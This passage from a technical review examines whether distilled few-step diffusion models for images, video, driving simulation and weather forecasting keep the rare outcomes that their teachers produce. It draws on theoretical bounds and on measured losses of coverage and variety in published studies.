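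Geng and colleagues trained MeanFlow directly on data, without a teacher, and reached an FID of 3.43 on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels with one network evaluation. A retention ratio for a model trained this way must be measured against something other than a teacher, such as a many-step model trained on the same data. When developers use MeanFlow for distillation, the teacher supplies the velocity $v$.

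### Why the objective is not mode-seeking

The consistency loss does not favour likely outcomes, so few-step students are not all mode-seeking. The loss trains the student to send each noise vector where the teacher sends it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency*, class consistency methods as mode-covering because they train on real or teacher-generated data rather than the student's own samples. Li and colleagues also class them as mode-covering, describing them as regression onto the teacher's endpoints.

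The label is loose because the consistency loss, unlike a forward KL divergence, stays finite when the student drops an outcome. If the student maps all the noise that should produce a hazard of probability $h$ to ordinary outcomes a distance $D$ away, the mean squared error at the endpoint is $hD^2$. The same factor of $h$ makes the penalty so small in distribution matching.

The advantage of consistency distillation is that its training samples, unlike those in distribution matching, come from a dataset, so pedestrians keep appearing even if the student generates none. In one set of tests, Zheng and colleagues trained for 10,000 iterations with batches of 64. If one clip in 10,000 contained a given hazard, that hazard would have appeared about 64 times, each time at a single noise level. Developers could also show such clips more often without changing the target, because the teacher's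 path from a noisy point does not depend on how often that point comes up in training. Doing the same with a MeanFlow model trained on data alone would change the target, because the frequencies in the data determine the model's velocity.

Lu and Song, like Zheng et al., applied guidance to the teacher during distillation. Guidance narrows the range of the teacher's outputs, so even a student that matched the teacher perfectly would have that narrower range.

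Song and colleagues measured recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the model generates:

| Dataset | Teacher, 79 evaluations | Student, 1 step | Student, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Bedrooms | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Cats | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

Recall fell on all three datasets, so mode-covering training did not fully preserve variety. But Lu and Song's later two-step students had precision (the share of generated images that look realistic) and recall comparable to the teacher's, while a student trained by distribution matching lost recall, especially under strong guidance. Recall is still far too coarse to detect the loss of a one-in-10,000 event, and a consistency-trained baseline for weather forecasting was underdispersed, meaning its forecasts varied too little.

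### A small shift in the noise boundary

Suppose a single direction in the starting noise determines whether a collision happens. The noise value along that direction follows a standard normal distribution, and the teacher produces a collision when the value exceeds 3.72, which happens with probability 0.0001. If the student moves this boundary to 3.89 but otherwise matches the teacher exactly, the collision probability drops to 0.00005 and the retention ratio is 0.5, even though the outcome changes for only one noise vector in 20,000.

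The same shift of 0.17 would matter much less for a common event. An outcome with even odds has its boundary at 0, and moving it to 0.17 lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.43. The probability of a rare event changes by a larger proportion because the normal density falls steeply in the tail. The boundary can also shift the other way, and at 3.55 the collision probability would nearly double, to 0.00019.

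Smoothing can make severe collisions rarer and contact more common. Suppose the teacher's impact speed jumps from 0 to 10 metres per second at 3.72, but the student can't reproduce the jump and raises the speed steadily between 3.55 and 3.89. Collisions at the full 10 metres per second are then half as common as in the teacher, while contacts at any speed are almost twice as common. Collisions at 5 metres per second or more keep their original probability. Whether the student underweights the hazard therefore depends on how severe an impact has to be to count.

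Squared error tends to push the ramp in the direction that makes serious collisions rarer. Noise values just below the boundary are more common than values just above it, so errors below it add more to the total squared error. If the student's ramp had to be a full unit wide, the best squared-error fit to the teacher's jump would centre it at about 3.86. Collisions at 5 metres per second or more would fall to 57% of their original frequency, and those at 10 metres per second or more to about 7%. Contacts at any speed would become nearly four times as common, but most would be too gentle to matter.

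Real noise has many thousands of dimensions, and the region of noise that produces a hazard need not have a flat edge. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among regions of equal probability, one with a flat edge loses the least when its boundary moves inwards by a given distance. If a region of any shape has a probability of 0.0001 and its boundary moves inwards by 0.17 everywhere, it loses at least half of that probability. That distance is very small compared with the typical length of a noise vector, which is about 100 in 10,000 dimensions.

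### How errors build up between noise levels

The student learns each noise level from the one below it, so mistakes also pass upwards. Suppose it correctly turns a slightly noisy clip into a pedestrian stepping out, but turns the next, noisier point on the same denoising path into an empty road. The loss penalises that one disagreement. At every higher level, the student may produce an empty road from both points it compares, and the loss there is zero even though both outputs are wrong. One-step generation uses only the highest level, so it would then produce the empty road.

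Zheng and colleagues describe a related problem in continuous-time training. The training target combines the teacher's velocity with the derivative of the student's own output. As the noise level rises, the teacher's contribution falls to zero, so at high noise the student learns mainly from its own output. They found that this feedback amplifies earlier errors and is fragile at the low numerical precision that developers use for large models.

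*Iterating Consistency Models* (Spagnoletti, Haji-Ali and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that adds up these errors. The bound is on the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples from one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For a single jump, $W_2$ is at most the sum of the student's root-mean-square disagreements between neighbouring noise levels, plus a second sum for errors in the teacher's score. Only the first sum matters when comparing the student with the teacher.

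If a hazard has probability $h$ and lies at least a distance $D$ from every ordinary outcome, a student that never produces it has a $W_2$ of at least $D\sqrt{h}$, which is $0.01D$ for a one-in-10,000 hazard. The bound therefore rules out losing the hazard completely only if the disagreements add up to less than 1% of the distance between a clip with a pedestrian and a clip of an empty road.

### How steep the map has to be

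To avoid half-formed pedestrians, a student has to switch its output from an empty road to a pedestrian over a small change in the noise. The Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two inputs, measures how steep this switch can be. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) proves that the exact flow map's Lipschitz constant is finite under fairly general conditions, but it can be very large. According to *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026), well-separated modes can make the teacher's path equation so sensitive at low noise that long jumps become difficult to distil.

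Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out how steep a map must be. For two Gaussian clusters with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, each with standard deviation $\sigma$ and with their centres a distance $\Delta$ apart, any map that produces them exactly from normal noise satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip} \ge \sigma\exp\left[\frac{\Delta^2}{8\sigma^2} - \frac{\big(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)\big)^2}{2}\right]$$

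where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$ and $\Delta=10$, two equal clusters require a Lipschitz constant of at least 268,000. If one cluster has a weight of only 0.0001, the bound drops to 266. Rare modes are easier in this respect, because the switch happens where noise vectors are scarce.

A map that is not steep enough must get some probabilities wrong. For two separate groups of outcomes a distance $d$ apart, where the larger has probability $\lambda$, Salmona and colleagues show that some event's probability must be off by at least

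$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\lambda)+\frac{d}{2\,\mathrm{Lip}}\right)-\lambda$$

In the first ramp example, $d$ is 10 metres per second and the ramp is 0.34 wide, so $d/(2\,\mathrm{Lip})$ is 0.17. For two equally likely groups, the minimum error is 0.068, or about 14% of each group's probability. For a one-in-10,000 hazard, it is only 0.00005, but that is half of the hazard's probability. An error of 0.00005 would not show up in an average score. The bound also does not determine whether the student underproduces the hazard or fills the gap with impossible half-collisions.

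These results assume the same limit on steepness everywhere. *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models* (Tam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and shows where the map has to be steep. If two groups of outcomes are separated by a gap of width $\Delta$, and the rarer group has probability $b$, then the map's steepness, integrated over the noise that lands in the gap, is at least $\Delta\,\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(b))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. For $b=0.0001$ this is about $0.0004\Delta$. If half-formed pedestrians have a probability of one in a million, the average steepness across the gap must be at least about $400\Delta$, so the pedestrian has to appear within roughly 1/400 of a unit of noise.

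Tam and colleagues extend this to approximate maps whose error in any event's probability is smaller than the probability of the rarer group. A student with an error of 0.0001 can therefore avoid the steep switch by dropping a one-in-10,000 hazard.

Heavy tails are harder to reproduce. Tam and colleagues prove that the variance of any output is at most the average squared steepness of the map that produces it, with similar results for higher moments, so very severe outcomes require a map that is very steep somewhere. If the steepness has a fixed limit $L$, Salmona and colleagues' inequality implies that severity can exceed its median by $3.72L$ with a probability of at most one in 10,000, and by twice that amount with a probability of at most one in 20 trillion. In a Student-t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, doubling a threshold far out in the tail cuts the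 probability only about fourfold. When Tam and colleagues trained normalizing flows, another type of generative model, on that distribution, the flows severely underestimated its tails. Flows trained on a mixture of two Gaussians missed one cluster entirely.

None of this proves that a particular video student loses hazards, because large networks can be steep and the bounds do not give their actual steepness. The teacher's flow map must meet the same requirements, but it can build up steepness gradually. To reach a total factor of 266, each of 50 steps needs a factor of only 1.12, whereas a one-step student needs the whole factor at once. In Salmona and colleagues' experiments, diffusion models reproduced separate modes even though their score networks had fairly small Lipschitz constants.

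### What extra steps change

MeanFlow can split the path into several jumps without adding noise. Over four jumps, a factor of 266 becomes about 4 per jump. In standard consistency sampling, the student instead jumps to an endpoint, adds fresh noise up to an intermediate level, and jumps again.

Adding fresh noise before the next jump can turn a safe sample into a hazardous one, but only if there is enough noise. Heavy noise makes an empty road barely recognisable, so the next jump may add a pedestrian stepping out, whereas after light noise the jump can only clean up the same empty road. Lu and Song add noise about twice as strong as the signal, which should allow such changes. Song and colleagues' recall scores all rose with a second step, though none reached the teacher's.

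Extra steps also add errors. In Spagnoletti and colleagues' analysis, each step multiplies the existing bound on $W_2$ by a factor $q$ and adds a new error $E$. If $q=0.5$ and $E=0.02$, a bound of 0.10 improves to 0.07, but a bound of 0.03 worsens to 0.035. *Convergence Of Consistency Model With Multistep Sampling Under General Data Assumptions* (2025) finds that a well-chosen second step improves the guarantee. *Align Your Flow* (2025), by contrast, uses a Gaussian example to argue that imperfect consistency models are flawed multi-step generators. In Spagnoletti and colleagues' Gaussian example, the error first falls and then rises as the sampler adds steps at lower and lower noise, which accounts for both results.

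For distributions that are far enough from having a single peak, Spagnoletti and colleagues' guarantee that a step shrinks earlier errors holds only at high noise, where the step also adds more new error. This limit applies to a student that has lost a separate kind of hazard, and finishing with several low-noise steps would mostly improve its picture quality.

### Consistency models with other losses mixed in

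Developers of large video models rarely use the consistency loss alone. When Zheng and colleagues did, the videos had blurry textures and objects that passed through each other. The second flaw could hide a hazard, since two cars that pass through each other may not register as a collision.

They fixed the quality by adding a distribution-matching loss. Of the four weights they tested for it, they chose 0.01, the smallest that kept good quality. Larger weights gave better-looking but less varied videos. At 0.01, a 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 84.43 on VBench, and its videos were visibly more varied than those of a student trained with distribution matching and an adversarial loss, which scored 84.56. Li and colleagues instead started with distribution matching and added a consistency loss to preserve more variety. Lu and Song list the consistency trajectory model, which has an adversarial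 loss, among methods that train jointly with a second network.

A model described as a consistency model may therefore also have had mode-seeking training, either in the same loss or in a later stage. Without the full training recipe, we cannot attribute its retention ratio to consistency distillation.

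## Coverage measured in distilled image and video models

Most direct comparisons of students with their teachers come from image generation, and a few from video. Researchers fix a prompt, draw many samples from both models, and check how much of the teacher's range the student covers. Students trained by distribution matching usually cover a narrower range than their teachers, while several trained by consistency distillation lose little, at least among outcomes common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

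### Success over many attempts

Wang, Wu and colleagues measured coverage with pass@k, a statistic from research on code generation. An automatic scorer checks whether an image satisfies its prompt, for example by showing both a couch and a horse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent images passes, averaged over the prompts $x$ of a benchmark:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-s(x))^k\right]$$

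Here $s(x)$ is the chance that a single image for prompt $x$ passes. At $k=1$, pass@k is the ordinary benchmark score. As $k$ grows, pass@k depends more on how many prompts the model can satisfy at all. Suppose a benchmark has two prompts, and a student always satisfies the first and never the second. The student's pass@k is 0.5 at every $k$. A teacher that satisfies each prompt 30% of the time scores 0.3 at $k=1$ but 0.76 at $k=4$.

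To estimate pass@k, the researchers drew $n=256$ images per prompt, counted the $c$ images that passed, and computed the chance that a random subset of $k$ images includes at least one pass:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Some scorers give a grade instead of a pass or fail. For those the researchers used best-of-k, the expected highest grade among $k$ images.

In 16 of the 20 comparisons between students and teachers, the teacher overtook the student early. The other four comparisons involved LCM-SDXL, a consistency-distilled version of SDXL that stayed ahead of its teacher on every benchmark. The table shows the remaining four students' results on one benchmark, GenAI-Bench, counting a grade of at least 0.8 as a success.

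| Teacher and student | Teacher overtakes at | Prompts the teacher never satisfied in 256 attempts | Prompts the student never satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Large, Turbo | 8 attempts | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| Sana, Sana-Sprint | 8 | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen-Image, Lightning | 4 | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| Z-Image, Turbo | 8 | 7.0% | 17.8% |

The widest gap was on another benchmark, GenEval2, where Z-Image failed every attempt at 1.1% of the 800 prompts and its student failed every attempt at 16.8%, a difference of about 125 prompts.

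Sana-Sprint combines consistency distillation with an adversarial loss, so its result isn't clear evidence against either. Guidance also complicates the comparison, because the researchers generally ran each model at its default settings, and a student's default guidance can differ from its teacher's. In their separate guidance tests, a scale of 7 left more prompts without a single success than a scale of 1 did in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. But moderate guidance did no visible harm to the image generator FLUX.1-dev on GenEval2, where a scale of 3.5 stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

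Pass@k also doesn't measure variety that has no effect on success. Wang and colleagues took three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its Turbo student both satisfied every time, and compared 100 images from each model using CLIP, a network that turns images into feature vectors. The teacher's images were on average 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's, but both models would have perfect pass@k scores at every $k$.

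### Mistakes by the scorer

With 256 attempts per prompt, a scorer that occasionally passes a wrong image will eventually mark some prompts as solved when the model cannot satisfy them. To measure how often wrong images pass, Wang and colleagues scored images against prompts they were not made for. One of 3,200 mismatched images passed on GenEval2, and none of 2,108 passed on GenAI-Bench. At the GenEval2 rate, a model that never satisfies a prompt would still have about an 8% chance of at least one false pass in 256 attempts. The student has more unsolved prompts than the teacher, so these errors raise its score more and cannot explain why it falls behind.

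Nearly correct images are more likely than unrelated ones to be wrongly scored as successes, so the researchers repeated the analysis requiring at least two successes per prompt. The value of $k$ at which the teacher overtook the distilled model changed by at most a factor of two, and the gaps at 256 attempts stayed about the same size.

An error rate of one in 3,200 is harmless here but too high for counting rare hazards. If a collision occurs in one of every 10,000 rollouts, a detector with that error rate would raise about three false alarms for each real collision. Because of these false alarms, a student that no longer produced the collision would still appear to produce it.

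### One teacher and three training losses

The five pairs differ in architecture and training data as well as in how their developers distilled them. To isolate the training loss, Wang and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step architecture with three different losses, using the same set of a million images:

- DMD2, the 2024 version of distribution matching distillation, which includes an adversarial loss.
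- Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD), which trains against real images without the distribution matching loss.
- MeanFlow, which learns the teacher's average velocity.

They tested checkpoints throughout training with 128 images per GenEval2 prompt. DMD2's best-of-64 score rose early and then declined, and the CLIP distances between its images shrank sharply. ADD's score also peaked early and stayed below the teacher's. Its images were less varied than the teacher's throughout, but did not become steadily more alike. The variety of MeanFlow's images stayed almost constant while its best-of-64 score improved and finished above the teacher's.

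Guidance makes the decline in DMD2 worse but is not its only cause, since the best-of-64 score fell late in training even at a guidance scale of 1. At a scale of 7, the final student scored below the teacher with eight or more attempts, and by more than 11 points with 64.

This is the best evidence that the choice of loss matters, because nearly everything else stayed fixed. It cannot separate the effects of reverse KL and adversarial training within DMD2, since no run used distribution matching alone. ADD's narrower output also weakens the case that an adversarial loss on real data increases variety, which Yin and colleagues reported for SDXL. MeanFlow's result is encouraging, but a student that outscores its teacher has changed how often some outcomes occur, and a retention ratio of 1 would require those frequencies to stay the same.

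### Video scores that rise while coverage falls

Wang and colleagues found a similar split in video. They drew 64 videos per prompt from several fast models based on the Wan video generator and graded them with VBench. Two students trained by distribution matching beat Wan on the first attempt but soon fell behind as attempts increased. A consistency-distilled student had lower picture quality than Wan at every number of attempts, but its prompt-matching scores tended to catch up.

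Li and colleagues compared teacher and student videos directly, without asking whether either satisfied a prompt. They generated 256 videos from each model, using 16 prompts and 16 random seeds, and converted each video into a feature vector with V-JEPA2, a network trained to represent video. Around each teacher video $v_j$ they drew a neighbourhood whose radius $r_j$ was the distance to its fifth-nearest teacher video. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one student video $u_i$:

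$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{j=1}^{256}\mathbf{1}\left[\min_i \lVert u_i-v_j\rVert \le r_j\right]$$

Precision is the share of student videos that lie in at least one teacher neighbourhood. A student that repeats one good video could have a precision of 1 and almost no coverage.

An exact copy of the teacher would score about 0.97 on coverage rather than 1, because some neighbourhoods would contain no student video by chance. With fresh random samples, a neighbourhood is empty when the five videos nearest its centre all come from the teacher, which happens about 3% of the time.

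The students in this study went through consistency distillation and then distribution matching. In the best-matched setting, where both stages aimed at the same 14-billion-parameter Wan model, coverage fell from 0.648 to 0.527 during the second stage, a loss of about 31 of the 256 neighbourhoods. Coverage also fell in the other three combinations of training data and teacher. Blurry videos can lie far from the teacher's in feature space even when their content is similar, so for the 0.648 figure Li and colleagues added noise to the student's videos and had a Wan model clean them up. Without this step, coverage before the second stage was 0.664, so the step did not create the drop.

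As distribution matching went on, the VBench score rose and then fell, as described earlier, while most of the coverage loss came at the start:

| Training step | VBench | Diversity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.6 | 1.319 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 84.4 | 1.297 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 84.7 | 1.292 | 0.53 |
| 2,500 | 83.9 | 1.272 | 0.53 |

Diversity here means the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct videos that equals 1 when all the videos are identical. Coverage fell fastest in the first 500 steps, when the VBench score was also improving fastest. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best VBench score would have picked step 1,000, after nearly all of the drop in coverage.

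VBench also ranked two starting students in the opposite order to their coverage. One made by distribution matching scored 82.41 on VBench and covered 0.324 of the teacher's neighbourhoods, while one made by consistency distillation scored 81.85 and covered 0.648.

Chen and colleagues observed a loss of variety in camera movement, which is closer to a physical quantity than a distance between feature vectors. They distilled a smaller Wan model with DMD2 and generated eight videos for each of 140 prompts. The student matched its teacher on an average of VBench quality scores (0.901 against 0.899). But the spread of the camera's estimated end positions fell from 30.6 to 9.1, and the spread of its whole paths from 26.7 to 4.3. This loss may not carry over to driving simulators, where the vehicle's motion largely determines the camera's path.

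### Where the variety disappears

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, found that most of the loss of variety in a four-step student comes from its first step. They used the image generator SD3-Medium, whose teacher takes 28 steps, so each student step replaces seven teacher steps. They generated images from ten starting noises for each of 100 prompts and measured variety as one minus the average cosine similarity between the features of the ten images. The teacher scored 0.269 and a student trained by distribution matching scored 0.214.

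They then had the teacher run its first seven steps and the student finish the image with its own last three, which were left unchanged. Diversity rose to 0.312 and increased for 98 of the 100 prompts. Replacing the student's first step accounted for 91% of the available gain, so handing more of the process to the teacher added little. The student's later steps could evidently still turn different intermediate images into different finished ones, but its first step had been making the intermediate images too similar.

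*Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) provides similar evidence. Its method trains only the first step on a target from the teacher, and it also preserves more variety.

The model sets the image's broad layout at the first step, when the image is nearly pure noise. In the left-turn example, this step probably determines whether a student generates an empty road or a pedestrian behind the van. If so, improving the later steps would make pedestrians look better without making them appear more often.

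The hybrid's diversity was higher than the teacher's, so it was not a faithful copy of the teacher either. Its images were further apart, but this could happen even if the missing kinds of image had not returned at the right frequencies. Tang and colleagues caution that distances between features do not measure the number of distinct kinds of output. Their measurements also cover only one type of network, and a student with a different design might lose variety elsewhere.

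### Students that lose little or nothing

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, came closest to measuring retention ratios. They compared how often particular outcomes appeared in 14 pairs of slow and fast image generators. A prompt such as "a photo of a car" leaves the colour open, so they drew 64 images from each model for each of 192 prompts and had a vision-language model label the main colour. Their main statistic was the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' colour frequencies, with an estimate of sampling noise subtracted. A value of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the probability has moved from some colours to others.

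Among the students, the distance ranged from 0.054 for LCM-SDXL to 0.303 for NitroFusion. DMD2 scored 0.235. SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning both use adversarial training but scored 0.254 and 0.060, so a student's training family is an imperfect guide to how much it shifts. People labelled 1,000 of the images, and their labels produced nearly the same ranking.

DMD2 and SDXL-Turbo made fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while the fast version of FLUX did the opposite. DMD2's shift closely resembled the effect of raising the teacher's guidance from its usual 5 to about 15, which fits the earlier finding that distillation builds guidance into the student. Changes in five commonly used measures of quality and general diversity each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift between objects.

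Frequencies can change even when variety does not. In 67 of 1,152 cases, the two models' colours were almost equally varied, but the uncorrected distance between them was at least 0.30. Checking only diversity would have missed these cases.

In pictures of occupations, LCM-SDXL and SDXL-Lightning showed no measurable increase in gender bias, but SDXL-Turbo was more biased. A consistency-distilled version of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 was slightly less biased than its teacher. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) compared the sex, race and age of generated people with real population figures, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. SDXL scored 89.3, and all three of its students scored lower, with Turbo at 87.8, LCM at 86.9 and Lightning at 85.8. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because *BiasIG* included race and age and compared each model with the real world. But they show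 that a student can preserve one attribute and shift another, so a good result for colour or gender doesn't establish that a student will preserve collisions.

*TWIST* (Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye, 2026) shows that SDXL-Lightning, the student whose colours barely shifted, produced nearly identical portraits of the bird's head for a prompt requesting a photo of a bald eagle. A count of colours would not have revealed this lack of variety, though the example is a single prompt chosen to illustrate the problem.

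Narrowing can also improve a model's outputs. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026), on distilling models that generate discrete tokens, notes that maximum-likelihood training makes teachers spread probability broadly. It suggests that its students beat their teachers because the students move more probability towards the main modes without collapsing onto them. If a teacher produces cars that melt into the road and its student does not, the student has lost coverage but its outputs are better. A coverage score counts that loss the same way as the loss of a plausible pedestrian.

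Distillation can also increase motion in video. When Tang and colleagues tested a DMD2 student released by Chen and colleagues, VBench rated a larger share of the student's videos than the teacher's as containing substantial motion (0.531 against 0.371). The student's videos for a given prompt were still much more alike than the teacher's. The added motion is evidence against the idea that distribution matching always suppresses dramatic events, though more motion does not necessarily mean more collisions.

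### What a few hundred samples can show

A batch of 256 samples gives little information about outcomes with probabilities below about 1%. Even the 12,288 images that Yin, Xu and colleagues labelled for each model would contain only about one instance of a one-in-10,000 outcome.

The feature-space coverage measured by Li and colleagues can also fail to detect that a student has lost a rare event. If only one of the 256 teacher videos shows a crash, its five nearest neighbours are all ordinary videos. Its neighbourhood is therefore large enough to include ordinary videos, and a student that never crashes would probably count as covering it. A distinct kind of event needs at least six examples among the 256, or about 2.3%, before its neighbourhoods can exclude ordinary videos.

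A model can have a small overall distance and still lose an outcome completely. LCM-SDXL had the best colour result, with a total variation distance of 0.054, but even at that distance an outcome with 5% probability could have disappeared. Losing a one-in-10,000 hazard would change the distance by at most 0.0001.

These studies also do not estimate a hazard's probability, because none of the benchmarks measures how often one physical event follows another from the same starting state. A model may succeed only rarely on a prompt because the prompt is difficult, whereas collisions are rare because of how traffic behaves.

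### Extrapolating to rarer outcomes

The training penalty for dropping an outcome shrinks with the outcome's probability, which is one reason to expect the pattern to continue or worsen. Nothing in the distribution matching loss would make a student keep a rarer outcome after dropping a more common one.

Wang and colleagues' controlled comparison shows some of this trend. The students trained with DMD2 and ADD reliably satisfied more prompts than the teacher did, but they also had more prompts with no successes at all. Strong guidance had the same effect, and it mainly affected prompts with low but nonzero success rates. Among successes common enough to appear in 256 samples, the less likely ones seem to decline most.

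How fast the loss would grow is another matter. Suppose a student halves the frequency of an outcome that its teacher produces once in 100 samples. Its retention ratio for rarer outcomes depends on what caused the loss:

| Assumed cause | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome loses the same proportion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The noise boundary moves by a fixed distance | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
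| The student raises the teacher's odds to a fixed power | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The second row uses the one-dimensional noise boundary from the discussion of consistency distillation, and the third uses a simple model of the sharpening caused by strong guidance. A student that drops whole clusters could also have a ratio of 0 for the rarer outcomes. All of these cases fit the same measurement at 1%, so the existing studies cannot supply a correction factor.

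The losses may also not carry over at all. A rare outcome does not necessarily have low density. A collision may differ from an ordinary near miss only by a small change in timing. It would then lie close to videos that the student produces often, and sharpening might barely affect it. A student could even overproduce a hazard, since the colour results show that individual outcomes can become more common.

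World models are also given more information than a short prompt contains, because they start from past frames and usually an action. When Yin, Xu and colleagues specified the colour in the prompt, the shift shrank by 74% to 90% across five students. A world model that receives the positions of every car in recent frames should likewise drift less from its teacher. But recent frames don't show a pedestrian who hasn't yet come into view, and for that part of the scene the model is in much the same position as an image generator whose prompt doesn't give the car's colour.

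It is reasonable to assume that students trained by distribution matching retain one-in-10,000 hazards no better than one-in-100 outcomes, unless measurements show otherwise. The evidence for consistency-distilled students is more favourable for outcomes with a 1% probability, but a boundary shift too small to notice at that frequency could still remove a large share of a much rarer hazard.

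## Extremes in distilled weather and driving simulators

Weather forecasting is the best available test of whether a student keeps its teacher's range of outcomes. Image benchmarks rarely include a correct answer for how often an outcome should occur, and weather forecasting comes closer to providing one. A forecaster runs a model many times from the current state of the atmosphere, with different random noise each time. The runs form an ensemble, and each run is one member. Within days the forecaster can compare the ensemble with what happened, and ERA5 supplies four decades of past cases. Storms that develop in the forecast are also sampled hazards, since nobody prompts the model to produce them.

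### Scoring an ensemble

The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Stock, Arcomano and Kotamarthi (2025), in *Swift*, a paper on a one-step weather model, define it for a single quantity, such as the wind speed at one place, as

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the wind will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the observed value. Lower scores are better. For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the estimate is

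$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m |x_m-y| \;-\; \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m\ne m'}|x_m-x_{m'}|$$

Yang and colleagues use "skill" for the average difference between the members and the observation, although a lower value is better, and "spread" for the average difference between members. The CRPS is the skill minus half the spread, and the spread-skill ratio is the spread divided by the skill. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so on average it is as far from a member as two members are from each other, and the ratio is 1. A ratio below 1 means the ensemble is underdispersed. Other groups divide the ensemble's standard deviation by the error of its mean, which also gives 1 for a calibrated ensemble but different values otherwise.

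*SimCast-S2S* (2026), a paper on rainfall forecasts several weeks ahead, notes that underdispersed forecasts give too little probability to the tails. But the CRPS can change little even when much of that probability is lost. In the earlier example, a student whose storm winds varied a quarter too little lost nearly all of the worst storms. If the teacher's distribution is the true one, that student's spread-skill ratio is 0.85, low enough to notice, but its CRPS is only 1.8% worse than the teacher's.

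The absence of a whole kind of event is harder to detect. If a hazard has probability $h$ and lies a distance $D$ from ordinary outcomes, leaving it out raises the expected CRPS by only $h^2D$. For a one-in-10,000 storm with winds 40 metres per second above normal, the increase is 0.0000004 metres per second, and the spread-skill ratio also barely changes.

### GenCast in one evaluation

Yang and colleagues cut GenCast's 39 network evaluations per 12-hour forecast step to one. Their student has GenCast's architecture and starts from its weights. For each starting state, training draws 24 student forecasts $X_S$ and 24 teacher forecasts $X_T$, and minimises

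$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X_T-X_S\| \;-\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X_S-X_S'\|$$

where $X_S$ and $X_S'$ are independent student forecasts, and the norm measures the distance between two complete weather states. Apart from a term that the student cannot affect, this is half the squared energy distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It extends the CRPS to many variables, with the teacher's forecasts in place of the observation.

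The energy-distance loss pulls every student forecast towards each teacher forecast, equally strongly at any distance, and pushes student forecasts away from one another. A hazard that the student never produces therefore still contributes to the gradient, which it would not do under reverse KL without added noise, but the contribution is small. Omitting a hazard of probability $h$ raises the energy-distance loss by $h^2D$, just as it does the CRPS, whereas the reverse KL penalty is about $h$. Making the hazard 100 times rarer cuts the KL penalty 100-fold and the energy-distance penalty 10,000-fold.

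The hazard also has to appear in the teacher's samples. Training used 1.92 million teacher forecasts over 20,000 steps, with four starting states per step. About 192 of those forecasts would contain a one-in-10,000 outcome, and a single storm covers only a few of the 65,160 grid cells that contribute to the norm.

A second loss term pulls the student's ensemble mean towards the weather recorded in ERA5. Yang and colleagues apply it to the mean because pulling every member towards the same observation could reduce variety. Because the student also learns from ERA5, it can correct some of the teacher's errors, and any difference between the two models is not purely an effect of distillation.

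The test used ten-day forecasts from 12 start dates, the 1st and 15th of each month from July to December 2022, with 25 members each on a one-degree grid. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also distilled GenCast into one-step students by consistency distillation and by DMD. Both students produced competitive ensemble means at short range, but their ensembles were underdispersed and their CRPS worsened faster with lead time. The energy-distance student preserved the teacher's spread better, and its CRPS stayed close to the teacher's. It matched or beat the teacher on most variables at short and medium range but fell behind at longer range. A ten-day forecast chains 20 student steps, so small errors can build up.

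The consistency result is a reason not to rely on the image studies, where consistency students often lost little variety. The DMD result is also notable because this version kept the regression onto teacher samples that recovered a missing cluster in Yin and colleagues' two-dimensional demonstration. The regression might even have narrowed the ensemble. GenCast's usual sampler adds fresh noise during sampling, so one starting noise can lead to several forecasts, and a student trained to reproduce them all would drift towards their average. Yang and colleagues built both baselines themselves, using the same optimiser settings as for their own method, and more tuning might have improved them.

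Yang and colleagues' only evidence on extremes is Typhoon Nanmadol, forecast from 13 to 19 September 2022 as it approached and crossed Japan. The energy-distance student had the lowest CRPS for the storm's position among the probabilistic models, and a smaller track error than the teacher for most of the period. The consistency student's track error was comparable, while the DMD student's track was badly wrong after 16 September. The energy-distance student also predicted a stronger storm core than GenCast did. This could be an improvement, since GenCast's peak winds tend to be too weak, but they report scores only for the storm's position.

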